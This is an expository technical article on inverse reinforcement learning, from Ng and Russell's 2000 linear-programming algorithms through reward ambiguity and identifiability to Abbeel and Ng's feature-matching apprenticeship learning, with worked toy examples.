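Arora and Doshi illustrate the difficulty of designing a reward function with a car merging onto a freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action near the junction that reduces the difference in speed between two neighboring cars, and −1 for one that increases it. This rewards matching the speed of traffic but ignores the gaps between cars, so a car could earn a high total while merging dangerously close to another. The designer can add a term for the gaps, but then has to decide how much it should count relative to speed. Recordings of good drivers contain information about that trade-off, even if the drivers could not quantify it.

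Arora and Doshi note that Russell also expected rewards to transfer to a changed environment better than policies do. The rewired two-state world illustrated this advantage. The argument is sound for the expert's true reward but weaker for an inferred one. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which fit the original behavior equally well can imply different behavior once the transition probabilities change.

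John Rust, who co-wrote that survey, is the economist who studied Harold Zurcher's engine replacements. Rawat and Rust write that economists mainly infer preferences to predict what would happen under a different policy, such as a new tax, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mainly want to train agents from demonstrations. Their description of inverse reinforcement learning fits the field after 2000 better than it fits Russell's abstract, in which understanding animals and people came first.

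### Human values

The rewards Russell discussed in the 1998 abstract were those of foraging bees, running horses and people performing particular skills. He did not write about giving machines human values or present inverse reinforcement learning as a way to keep powerful AI systems safe. The motives he and Ng gave in 2000 were equally limited.

Russell had thought about the control of advanced AI before 1998. He recalled in 2017 that it was already obvious in 1994 that machines smarter than people would raise an issue of control, but that he had not understood well why people would fail to keep control of them. By his recollection, he connected this concern with inverse reinforcement learning only about two decades later. As he recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he was on sabbatical in Paris in 2014 when he concluded that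 the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. A few months later, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, where he realized that machines unsure of what people prefer "could do some kind of inverse reinforcement learning to learn more."

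## 2000: The first algorithms, by linear programming

In 1998, Russell asked which rewards are consistent with an observed behavior and whether an efficient algorithm could find one. He and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, took up both questions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2000. They first characterized all the reward functions that make a known policy optimal. They then gave three algorithms for choosing among these rewards: one for a small number of states, one for infinitely many states, and one for cases where the expert's policy is known only through recorded runs.

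### The condition for optimality

We can assume without loss of generality that the expert takes the same action, a₁, in every state, because the observer can relabel the actions separately in each state so that a₁ is always the expert's choice. In the two-state world, a₁ means switching in L and staying in R, so it leads to R from both states.

Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, with one row per state, and let Pₐ be the matrix for some other action a. If r and V list the rewards and values of all the states, the Bellman equation for the expert's policy is V = r + γP₁V. Solving for V gives

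V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1.

The policy is optimal if no action in any state has a higher Q than a₁. Every action's Q in state s includes the same r(s), so this term cancels, and only the expected value of the next state matters. The requirement is that P₁V is at least PₐV in every row. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive in the same way:

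(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

The inverse equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s. Each row of the condition therefore compares the expected discounted reward that follows the expert's action with the reward that follows taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy.

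In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, the inverse has the rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), so V(L) = r(L) + 9r(R) and V(R) = 10r(R). The expert's action leads to R and the alternative leads to L, so the condition in both states is V(R) − V(L) ≥ 0, which simplifies to r(R) ≥ r(L).

A problem with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) of these inequalities, all linear in the rewards and so easy to compute with. But any constant reward, including zero in every state, satisfies them for every policy, because the two totals are then equal. Finding a reward that explains the behavior is therefore trivial, and the difficulty is to find an informative one. Constant rewards are the simplest example of this ambiguity, but a reward that varies from state to state can also satisfy the inequalities and misrepresent what the expert wants.

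### Choosing among the rewards

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding two preferences. They favored rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next-best action, and they favored small, simple rewards. The first algorithm combines these preferences in one optimization problem:

maximize Σ min [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r] − λ Σ |r(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and |r(s)| ≤ r_max in every state

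Both sums are over states, the minimum is over the actions other than a₁, and P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s. The term in square brackets is the expert's margin over action a. It equals the difference in Q between a₁ and a, divided by γ, so the minimum occurs at the next-best action. λ sets the penalty on large rewards. Without the bound r_max, multiplying a reward by ten could multiply the objective by ten, and the objective would have no maximum.

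This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The minimum and the absolute values fit this form once extra variables are added. For example, a new variable replaces each minimum and may not exceed any of the state's margins. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, and the solution is the best one overall, not just better than nearby ones.

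For the two-state world the objective is

2(r(R) − r(L)) − λ(|r(R)| + |r(L)|)

Raising r(R) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the first term and λ to the penalty, and so does lowering r(L) from 0 to −1. If λ is below 2, both changes improve the objective, so the program returns the most extreme rewards the bounds allow, r_max in R and −r_max in L. If λ is above 2, it returns zero in both states. If λ is exactly 2, many reward functions are equally good.

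With λ below 2 and r_max = 1, the program returns rewards of −1 and 1, whereas the original example used 0 and 1. The difference doesn't affect behavior here, but it shows that the program treats avoiding L and seeking R as equally plausible. Zhu and colleagues point out that an observer who knows rewards can't be negative can change the bounds accordingly. The program then returns exactly 0 and 1.

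A slightly larger example shows what the penalty is for. Three states, A, B and C, lie in a row from left to right. The actions are left and right, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. The expert always goes right, so it ends up in C and remains there. With γ = 0.9, the three margins add up to 3.8r(C) − 1.8r(B) − 2r(A). With r_max = 1, the program's answer depends on λ as follows:

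| λ | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ rises, the rewards become zero one at a time until only the destination has one, and then that becomes zero too. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold above which every reward is zero, and give a formula for it. They suggest searching for a λ just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

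### What the preferences assume

Neither preference is evidence about the expert. The program's only inputs are the policy and the dynamics, so two experts who behave alike get the same inferred rewards even if they want different things. An agent with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in A, B and C also goes right everywhere, but no value of λ in the table produces a positive reward for B. If someone later walled off C, this agent would wait in B, while a learner with the inferred rewards of 0, 0 and 1 would have no reason to prefer B to A.

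Maximizing the margin in effect assumes that the expert prefers its chosen actions as strongly as possible, so a habit can be mistaken for a strong preference. Suppose a commuter has two equally good routes home and always takes the one past the bakery. If the route is the only real decision in the model, the margin is the reward for the bakery's street minus the reward for the other street. When λ is below 1, the program gives the bakery's street the highest reward allowed and the other street the lowest. It gives home a reward of zero, because the commuter gets there either way.

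The penalty on large rewards assumes that the expert cares about only a few states. This is reasonable for a robot with one destination, but less reasonable for a driver, who cares a little about speed, distance and comfort at every moment.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead proposed requiring every margin to be at least 1 and minimizing the sum of absolute rewards. This excludes the all-zero reward, since its margins are 0, and removes the need to tune λ. The method doesn't always single out one reward, though. In the two-state world, rewards of 0 and 1 have the same sum of absolute values as −1 and 0, or −0.5 and 0.5.

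### Large state spaces

The first algorithm has one unknown for every state, so it can't handle a car whose position and speed vary continuously. For such problems, Ng and Russell made the reward a linear combination of d known features and solved for the weights α₁ to α_d.

The value of the expert's policy is then the same weighted sum of the values Vᵢ that the policy would have if each feature alone were the reward:

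V(s) = α₁V₁(s) + … + α_dV_d(s)

The observer computes or estimates each Vᵢ once, and the optimality condition becomes a set of linear inequalities in the d weights. But a continuous problem has infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many inequalities, so Ng and Russell checked the condition only at a finite sample of states.

The features bring another difficulty. They may not be able to express the expert's true reward, and then perhaps no weights except trivial ones make the expert optimal everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations at a price. In place of each margin x, the objective uses

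p(x) = x if x is at least 0, and 2x if x is negative

For example, suppose one set of weights gives margins of 3 and −1 in two sampled states, and another gives 1 and 0.5. Adding the margins would favor the first set, by 2 to 1.5. Doubling the penalty for negative margins reduces the first set's score to 3 − 2 = 1, below the second set's 1.5. The problem is still a linear program, and bounds on the weights keep the answer finite.

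Checking that the expert's action is best in a sample of states doesn't guarantee that it is best in the states between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) addresses this by writing the rewards and transition probabilities as infinite series of basis functions. The optimality condition then has the same form as Ng and Russell's, but with infinite matrices, which an algorithm can truncate to a finite size.

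### Learning from recorded runs

Someone watching an expert rarely knows the whole policy. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recorded runs and a way to simulate other policies. It compares the expert with a growing list of competitors, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it step by step:

1. Start with one randomly generated policy.
2. For the expert and every policy on the list, estimate the value from the starting state as a function of the weights. For each feature, this means averaging its discounted total over many runs.
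3. Solve a linear program for the weights that make the expert look best against the list. The objective adds up p(expert's value − competitor's value) over all the competitors.
4. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the two-state world, suppose every run starts in L, and the features are "in L" and "in R". The expert spends one step in L and the rest in R, so its discounted totals are 1 and 9. If the first competitor always stays in L, its totals are 10 and 0. The expert's advantage is then 9(α_R − α_L), which is largest when α_R is as high and α_L as low as possible. The best policy for this reward goes straight to R, as the expert does, so no choice of weights can separate the two.

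In a larger problem, an early guess at the reward often has a loophole. If the first policy compared with the expert's drives off the road, the program may produce a reward that depends only on staying on the road. The best policy for that reward might be to park. The program then adds parking to the list of policies, and the next reward has to favor the expert's driving over parking. However, the objective adds up the expert's advantages over all the listed policies, so a large advantage over a very bad early policy can outweigh a small one over a policy that is nearly as good as the expert's. The quadratic program that Abbeel and Ng used in 2004 maximizes the smallest advantage instead.

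The loop also takes a lot of computation, because every round solves a complete forward problem and simulates the new policy many times. Ron Parr of Brown University called it a "not very practical/efficient but still important first step" in his lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024).

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a toy problem with a known true reward.

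The first test used a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move in the four compass directions, but 30 percent of the time it moves in a random direction. It receives a reward of 1 in the upper right corner, where the run ends, and nothing elsewhere. The algorithm received the full optimal policy and the exact transition probabilities, which gave it 75 inequalities for 25 unknown rewards. As λ rose, the estimated reward became simpler. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation of all three tests, Shaz-5 reports an estimated reward close to the true one.

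Zhu and colleagues later ran the same algorithm on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, with a 10 percent chance of a random move. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94 percent of the squares, and the calculation took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. They said other methods typically need minutes at this scale. The original linear program is still a good method for small problems where the expert's policy is fully known.

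The second test was the mountain car, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the algorithm had to build a reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of position. Shaz-5 reports that the result captured the structure of the true reward. The lecture slides *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning; Apprenticeship learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe a second version, in which the car earns 1 in an area at the bottom of the valley and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99.

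Ng and Russell tested the algorithm for recorded runs on a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves 0.2 in a chosen direction inside a unit square, and random noise shifts it by up to 0.1 along each axis. The true reward is 1 in the upper right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. According to the same slides, they used a 15 by 15 array of bell-shaped features and estimated the value of each policy from 5,000 runs of 30 steps. Stopping after 30 steps loses little, because a reward at that point is worth about 4 percent as much as an immediate one.

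The policy that was optimal for the recovered reward differed from the true optimal policy on 3 to 10 percent of actions. But when Ng and Russell scored both policies with the true reward, they found no significant difference in quality. This is possible because many choices on a grid hardly matter. An agent halfway along the diagonal can go up and then right, or right and then up, and arrive just as soon either way.

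The tests show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold. Ng and Russell computed the experts' policies from the true rewards, so the experts were optimal by construction and no human gave demonstrations. In the two grid worlds, the true reward was also zero almost everywhere, which best suits a preference for simple rewards. The 5,000 runs are also far more than anyone would ask of a human driver.

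### Experts who make mistakes

A single mistake by the expert can defeat the first algorithm, as the corridor of three states shows. Suppose the expert still goes right in A and C but mistakenly goes left in B. For this policy to be optimal, the value of B must be at least that of A, the value of A at least that of C, and the value of C at least that of B. All three values must therefore be equal, and so must the rewards. Only uninformative rewards remain, and with any positive λ the program returns a reward of zero in every state.

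Allowing violations with a doubled penalty doesn't help in this case. The three margins add up to zero whatever the rewards are, so if any margin is positive, another is negative and counts twice. Every informative reward therefore scores below zero, while a constant reward scores zero.

An observer with many recordings could filter out the expert's occasional lapses by taking the most common action in each state. This works less well in states the expert rarely visits, where the only recorded action may be a lapse.

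Filtering doesn't help if the expert consistently does something the model can't represent. A courier in the two-state world who picks up parcels in L and delivers them in R always switches states. This policy is optimal only if L and R have equal rewards, so the program again returns zeros, even though the courier is behaving sensibly. The state should have included whether the courier is carrying a parcel.

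Ng and Russell left open the cases where the observer records the actions wrongly, the agent chooses its actions noisily or suboptimally, or its behavior is strongly inconsistent with optimality, as Dong and Wang (2024) summarize in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Dong and Wang corrected the observed policy by looking for the nearest policy that some reward makes optimal. They tested this on the 5 by 5 grid by making the expert move down, away from the goal, in up to four squares. They report recovering the reward exactly with up to three wrong squares and almost exactly with four.

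It is hard to tell what produced this result, because a reward of zero makes the observed policy optimal without any correction, and their published objective doesn't exclude it. On the continuous grid, their average error per cell was between 0.08 and 0.16. An estimate of zero everywhere would have had an average error of 0.04, since the true reward is 1 in only 4 percent of the square. As Arora and Doshi warned, distance from the true reward is a poor measure of success.

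Zhu and colleagues dealt with experts who change goals. They tested an agent on a 48-by-48 grid, where it chased a reward that jumped to a random square whenever the agent reached it. Taken together, the agent's 2,022 recorded actions constantly conflicted with one another, so Zhu and colleagues divided the recording at the 48 points where the reward moved. They solved a separate linear program for each segment, checking the optimality condition only in the states visited. They located every reward correctly, and the inferred rewards predicted 94 percent of the agent's actions. But they told the algorithm when the reward had moved, which someone observing a human or an animal would also have to infer.

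Errors in the estimated dynamics can cause similar trouble even if the expert is perfect. Komanduru and Honorio studied an observer who estimates the transition probabilities from samples. If some reward makes the expert's action better than every alternative by a clear margin in every state, small errors do no harm. The number of samples needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of states and the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. If every reward that fits leaves the expert's action tied with another in some state, a tiny error can break the tie the wrong way and exclude the true reward, and no finite number of samples can rule this out.

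A more general remedy is to let the expert fall short in any state and penalize the shortfall. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of Ng and Russell's program in which the expert's action should beat every alternative by at least 1, with a separate slack variable for each state and action to absorb any shortfall. This keeps the problem solvable when the expert errs. However, the program does not model which errors are likely, so it distinguishes a slip between two nearly equal actions from a steady pattern of bad choices only by the amount of slack each requires.

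## Why behavior does not determine a reward function

Ng and Russell's linear programs needed rules for choosing among reward functions because many reward functions fit the same behavior. The methods of the next ten years differed in large part in how they made this choice or avoided it.

Several things make the reward function ambiguous: the scale of the rewards, constants added to them, a family of changes called potential-based shaping, states the expert never visits, and the limited number of recordings. Collecting more recordings reliably reduces only the last problem, which is sampling error.

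### Scale and constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes none of an optimal agent's decisions. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change them either if the agent acts forever, because every run then gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ). But adding a constant can change the agent's decisions in a task that ends. An agent that loses 1 per step until it leaves a maze will hurry to the exit. If someone adds 2 to each of those rewards, the agent gains 1 per step and will stay inside as long as it can.

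An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the scale of the rewards than one who never does. Under the logit formula, an expert choosing between two options picks the better one 73 percent of the time if its reward is 1 unit higher, and 95 percent of the time if it is 3 units higher. But the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to noise, so doubling both leaves the expert's behavior unchanged. The observer therefore has to assume a noise level to recover the scale.

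### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping comes from research on making reinforcement learning faster. An agent learns slowly if it gets a reward only at the end of a task, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way, but these can teach unintended behavior. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

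To prevent this, the added rewards should sum to zero around any loop, as slides from Brown University (2024) explain for the case without discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule a year before the first inverse algorithms appeared. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

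F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the optimal policies stay exactly the same, whatever potentials the designer chooses. To prove it, take any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀).

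This amount depends on where the run starts but not on what the agent does afterwards. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's value at s₀ by Φ(s₀) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Without discounting, the proof requires every run to end in a state with zero potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping or positive rescaling alters the optimal policy for some transition probabilities. Adding a constant to the reward in a task that never ends is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state.

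The theorem lets a designer add hints without changing the task, but it also means that an observer can't determine the states' potentials from the expert's behavior. In the two-state world, suppose the potentials equal the values of the states, 9 for L and 10 for R. Staying in L then earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and switching earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. In R, staying earns 0 and switching earns −0.9. The shaped reward no longer shows that R is the better state and only penalizes the actions that the expert avoids.

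### Unvisited states and limited data

Recorded runs show the expert's choices only in the states that the expert entered. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity this adds. With unlimited data, a noisily rational expert eventually tries every action in every state it can reach, so the added ambiguity is only about unreachable states. An optimal expert may never enter most of the states it could reach. The rewards in those states can vary greatly, but they can't be so high that the expert should have gone there.

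For example, suppose a commuter's usual route home has a value of 10, and the commuter never takes a certain side street. The observer can infer that going home by the side street has a value of at most 10, but it could be 9 or −1,000. The difference matters if the city closes the usual route.

Even in states the expert visits, a few recordings give only a rough idea of the expert's habits. If a driver takes one of two roads on 7 out of 10 trips, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability runs from 35 to 93 percent, so the driver might prefer either road. With 700 out of 1,000 trips, the interval narrows to 67 to 73 percent. However, no number of trips would reveal the potentials.

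### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, observed that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. A learner can use any of the shaped rewards if it only has to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which the expert acted. If the environment changes, which shaped reward it uses can matter a great deal.

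Suppose an agent in state S has two actions. Action a leads to X, action b leads to Y, and the task ends after either. The true reward is 1 in X and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting. Now suppose the reward is shaped with a potential Φ that is 5 in Y and 0 in every other state. Shaping adds 5 when the agent chooses b and subtracts 5 when it leaves Y. The totals are still 1 for a and 0 for b, so both rewards favor a, and an observer can't distinguish the true reward from the shaped one by watching the agent.

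Suppose the observer happens to learn the shaped version, and someone then reroutes b to lead straight from S to the end. The learned reward for b stays at 5.

| Action in S | True total before | Learned total before | True total after | Learned total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 | 5 |

The learner now chooses b and, apart from the bonus for that choice, collects nothing, when it could have collected a reward of 1. On the old route, the loss of 5 on leaving Y canceled the bonus. The new route skips Y, so the learner keeps the bonus.

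This is consistent with the theorem, which holds for any transition probabilities as long as the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually enters. For a move from S to the end, the correct term is Φ(end) − Φ(S) = 0, not 5. But the observer doesn't know that the 5 is shaping and never saw a move from S straight to the end.

The example casts doubt on the claim, which The Gradient attributes to Ng and Russell, that the reward function is the most transferable definition of a task. An inferred reward may transfer no better than a copied policy. In the two-state world, suppose a learner has the shaped reward that penalizes the actions the expert avoids, and someone swaps the effects of "stay" and "switch". The learner still gets 0 for choosing "switch" in L and −0.9 for choosing "stay", so it keeps choosing "switch" and never leaves L, which is how the copied policy failed.

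Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to action values. An expert's choice depends on each action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and behavior in one environment doesn't show how much of the total comes from each. When the environment changes, the immediate reward should stay the same but the value of what follows should change, so a learner that has divided the total wrongly will carry the wrong reward into the new environment.

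### Exactly which rewards fit

Ng and Russell characterized which reward functions make a given policy optimal when rewards depend only on the state. From 2021 on, theorists extended this result to more general rewards and to noisily rational experts. Most of these later results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert chooses actions.

For an optimal expert, Skalse and colleagues showed that the observer can pick any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state. A reward then fits if

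r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

in every state, with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Besides the values, the observer can freely choose how much worse each rejected action is. In the two-state world, staying in L could be worse than switching by 0.9 or by 900. The result also assumes that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so that the observer can see which ones are tied. A commuter who always takes the same one of two equally good routes violates this assumption.

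Noisily rational experts reveal more, because the frequencies of their choices show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues studied an expert who maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, which leads to logit choice probabilities like those in Rust's model. If π(a | s) is the probability of each action and λ is the noise level, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

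r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state, and turns out to be the expert's value function. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is simply the logarithm of its probability times λ, which is another case of a policy rewritten as a reward.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this holds "regardless of how rich the data is" and credits the theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement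 Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

The ambiguity is greater if the reward can also depend on the next state. Suppose a person regularly buys a lottery ticket that wins 10 percent of the time, and that winning is worth 10 and losing 0. The average reward is 1. A reward of −8 for winning and 2 for losing also averages 1, so it explains the purchases equally well. If the chance of winning rises to 50 percent, the true reward averages 5 and the alternative averages −3. Skalse and colleagues proved that for rewards of this kind, the original behavior places no constraint on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities change. They acknowledged that this result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state.

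*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of problems in which the ambiguity almost disappears. In these problems, actions have predictable effects, the task lasts a fixed number of steps from a known start, and the reward function doesn't change over time. A noisily rational expert picks each run with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one run is about 2.7 times as likely as another, its total is higher by 1. The observer can work out every run's total, up to a constant, and solve a system of linear equations for the rewards of individual actions.

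This works if the possible runs are varied enough. When the agent can get from any state and action to any other, and the task lasts long enough, the reward remains ambiguous exactly when the lengths of all possible loops share a common factor greater than 1. Consider a delivery driver who always alternates between depots and customers, so that every loop has an even number of steps. If γ is 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every depot and subtracting 10 from that of every customer does not change the driver's choices, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The observer therefore can't tell whether the driver likes meeting customers. If the driver can also wait at a depot, that creates a loop of length one, and the reward becomes identifiable up to a constant. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues suggested that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value in a maze should let them stay in place.

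The fixed length of the task supplies the extra information. An expert with three steps left may behave differently from one with thirty, and the same reward function has to explain both. Cao and colleagues extended the result to some problems with random transitions. Kim and colleagues showed that it can't cover all of them. In their example, every action leads to a random state, so an expert can't act on a preference for one state over another, and no observer can detect that preference.

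### Watching the expert in more than one environment

A shaped reward that fits behavior in one environment may not fit it in another. In the example with X and Y, a noisily rational expert with a noise level of 1 chooses *a* 73 percent of the time both before and after the change to *b*. The learned reward, with its bonus of 5, predicts that the expert will choose *b* 98 percent of the time after the change, so a few observations made after the change would rule that reward out.

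An expert with a different discount factor can also expose the error. If γ is 0.5, the true totals are 0.5 for a and 0 for b. The learned reward gives 0.5 for a but 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for b, so it wrongly predicts that the expert will choose b, even in the original environment.

Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two noisily rational experts with the same reward is generally enough to determine that reward up to an additive constant, if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ sufficiently. This holds exactly when shaping in one environment never changes rewards in the same way as shaping in the other, unless at least one of the potentials is constant. They cite an earlier result by Amin and Singh that, if experts are perfectly optimal and rewards depend only on the state, behavior in a suitable set of environments determines the reward up to an additive constant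 and scale.

Two environments that differ only slightly are much less useful. The observer has to solve equations based on the difference between the two policies, and when that difference is small, minor errors in estimating the policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. The experts must also share the same reward. Two drivers in different cities may want different things as well as use different roads.

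Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to new environments if the observed environments have linearly independent transition matrices, even if those environments don't fully determine the reward.

In 1998, Russell asked how to design experiments that reveal as much as possible about a reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for a learner that can choose, from a fixed list, the environments in which it watches the expert. The learner first cycles through the list to get a reliable estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment in which behavior depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

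They proved that after the initial phase, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the learner's worst shortfall across the list, regardless of the list's length. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. But the guarantee assumes that the observer knows the relevant features and the expert's noise level. In an environment outside the list, some error can remain no matter how long the observer watches the expert in the listed environments.

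An observer with only one environment has to assume something about the reward instead. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward either changes rarely over time or combines a small number of features. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy, which selects a single reward from all those that fit the observed behavior. It estimates this reward and the best behavior in the new environment together, so that errors in the reward estimate have less effect on the estimate of the best behavior.

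This reduces statistical error, but the result still depends on the assumption being correct. In the example with X and Y, suppose the observer assumes that action b and both later states have a reward of zero. The only reward that fits then gives 1 for choosing a. It correctly favors a after someone reroutes b. But if someone reroutes a straight to the end instead, it still gives 1 for choosing a, although a no longer passes through X.

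For problems with two players, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses to the other player as a player's actual reward does. This is a more modest goal than recovering the exact reward. Abbeel and Ng had a similarly modest aim in 2004, which was to match a single expert's performance.

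## 2004: Apprenticeship learning by matching features

Reward ambiguity matters less when the goal is only to do the expert's job well. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng, then both at Stanford University, aimed to earn about as much of the expert's true reward as the expert does, without trying to identify that reward.

Abbeel and Ng had a practical motive, since they could drive but could not write down a reward for driving well. Designers in this position usually adjust the reward by hand until the machine behaves acceptably. From talking to engineers in industry and from their own work on several robots, Abbeel and Ng concluded that this step was keeping reinforcement learning out of many applications. People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating rather than by listing the weights in a reward.

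### Feature expectations

The reward is linear in known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), and every feature lies between 0 and 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …

This is a list with one number per feature. Because the reward is linear, the value of the policy is

V(π) = w · μ(π)

In the two-state world, the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, are its totals of 1 for "in L" and 9 for "in R". The weights are used only in the last step, so an observer who doesn't know them can still estimate μ_E by averaging the totals over recorded runs.

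Suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, written ‖·‖₂. Then

|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that if two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up, the total is never larger than the product of the vectors' lengths. The second holds if the length of w is at most 1. Abbeel and Ng guaranteed this by assuming that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which also keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The assumption doesn't rule out any behavior, because the scale of the rewards doesn't affect what an optimal agent does.

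The bound holds for all such weights at once, so the learner does not need to identify the expert's weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents feature matching as the way to address reward ambiguity.

Matching feature expectations is also necessary for this guarantee to hold for every possible reward. If two policies' feature expectations are a distance d apart, a reward whose weight vector has length 1 and points along the difference gives the policies values exactly d apart. But matching the features doesn't mean matching the actions, since different actions can lead to the same feature expectations.

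### The max-margin algorithm

Checking every policy for a match is hopeless. Even a grid of 25 squares with four actions has more than 10¹⁵ policies that assign one action to each square. The algorithm instead builds up a short list of policies and uses a guess at the reward to find each new one:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest possible lead over the best policy on the list. Call this lead t.
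3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Find an optimal policy for the reward with these weights.
5. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Written out, it is

maximize t, subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) + t for every policy π on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Unlike Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded runs, this one counts only the expert's smallest lead. The limit on the length of w is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here the expert is the only point in one group, and the listed policies form the other.

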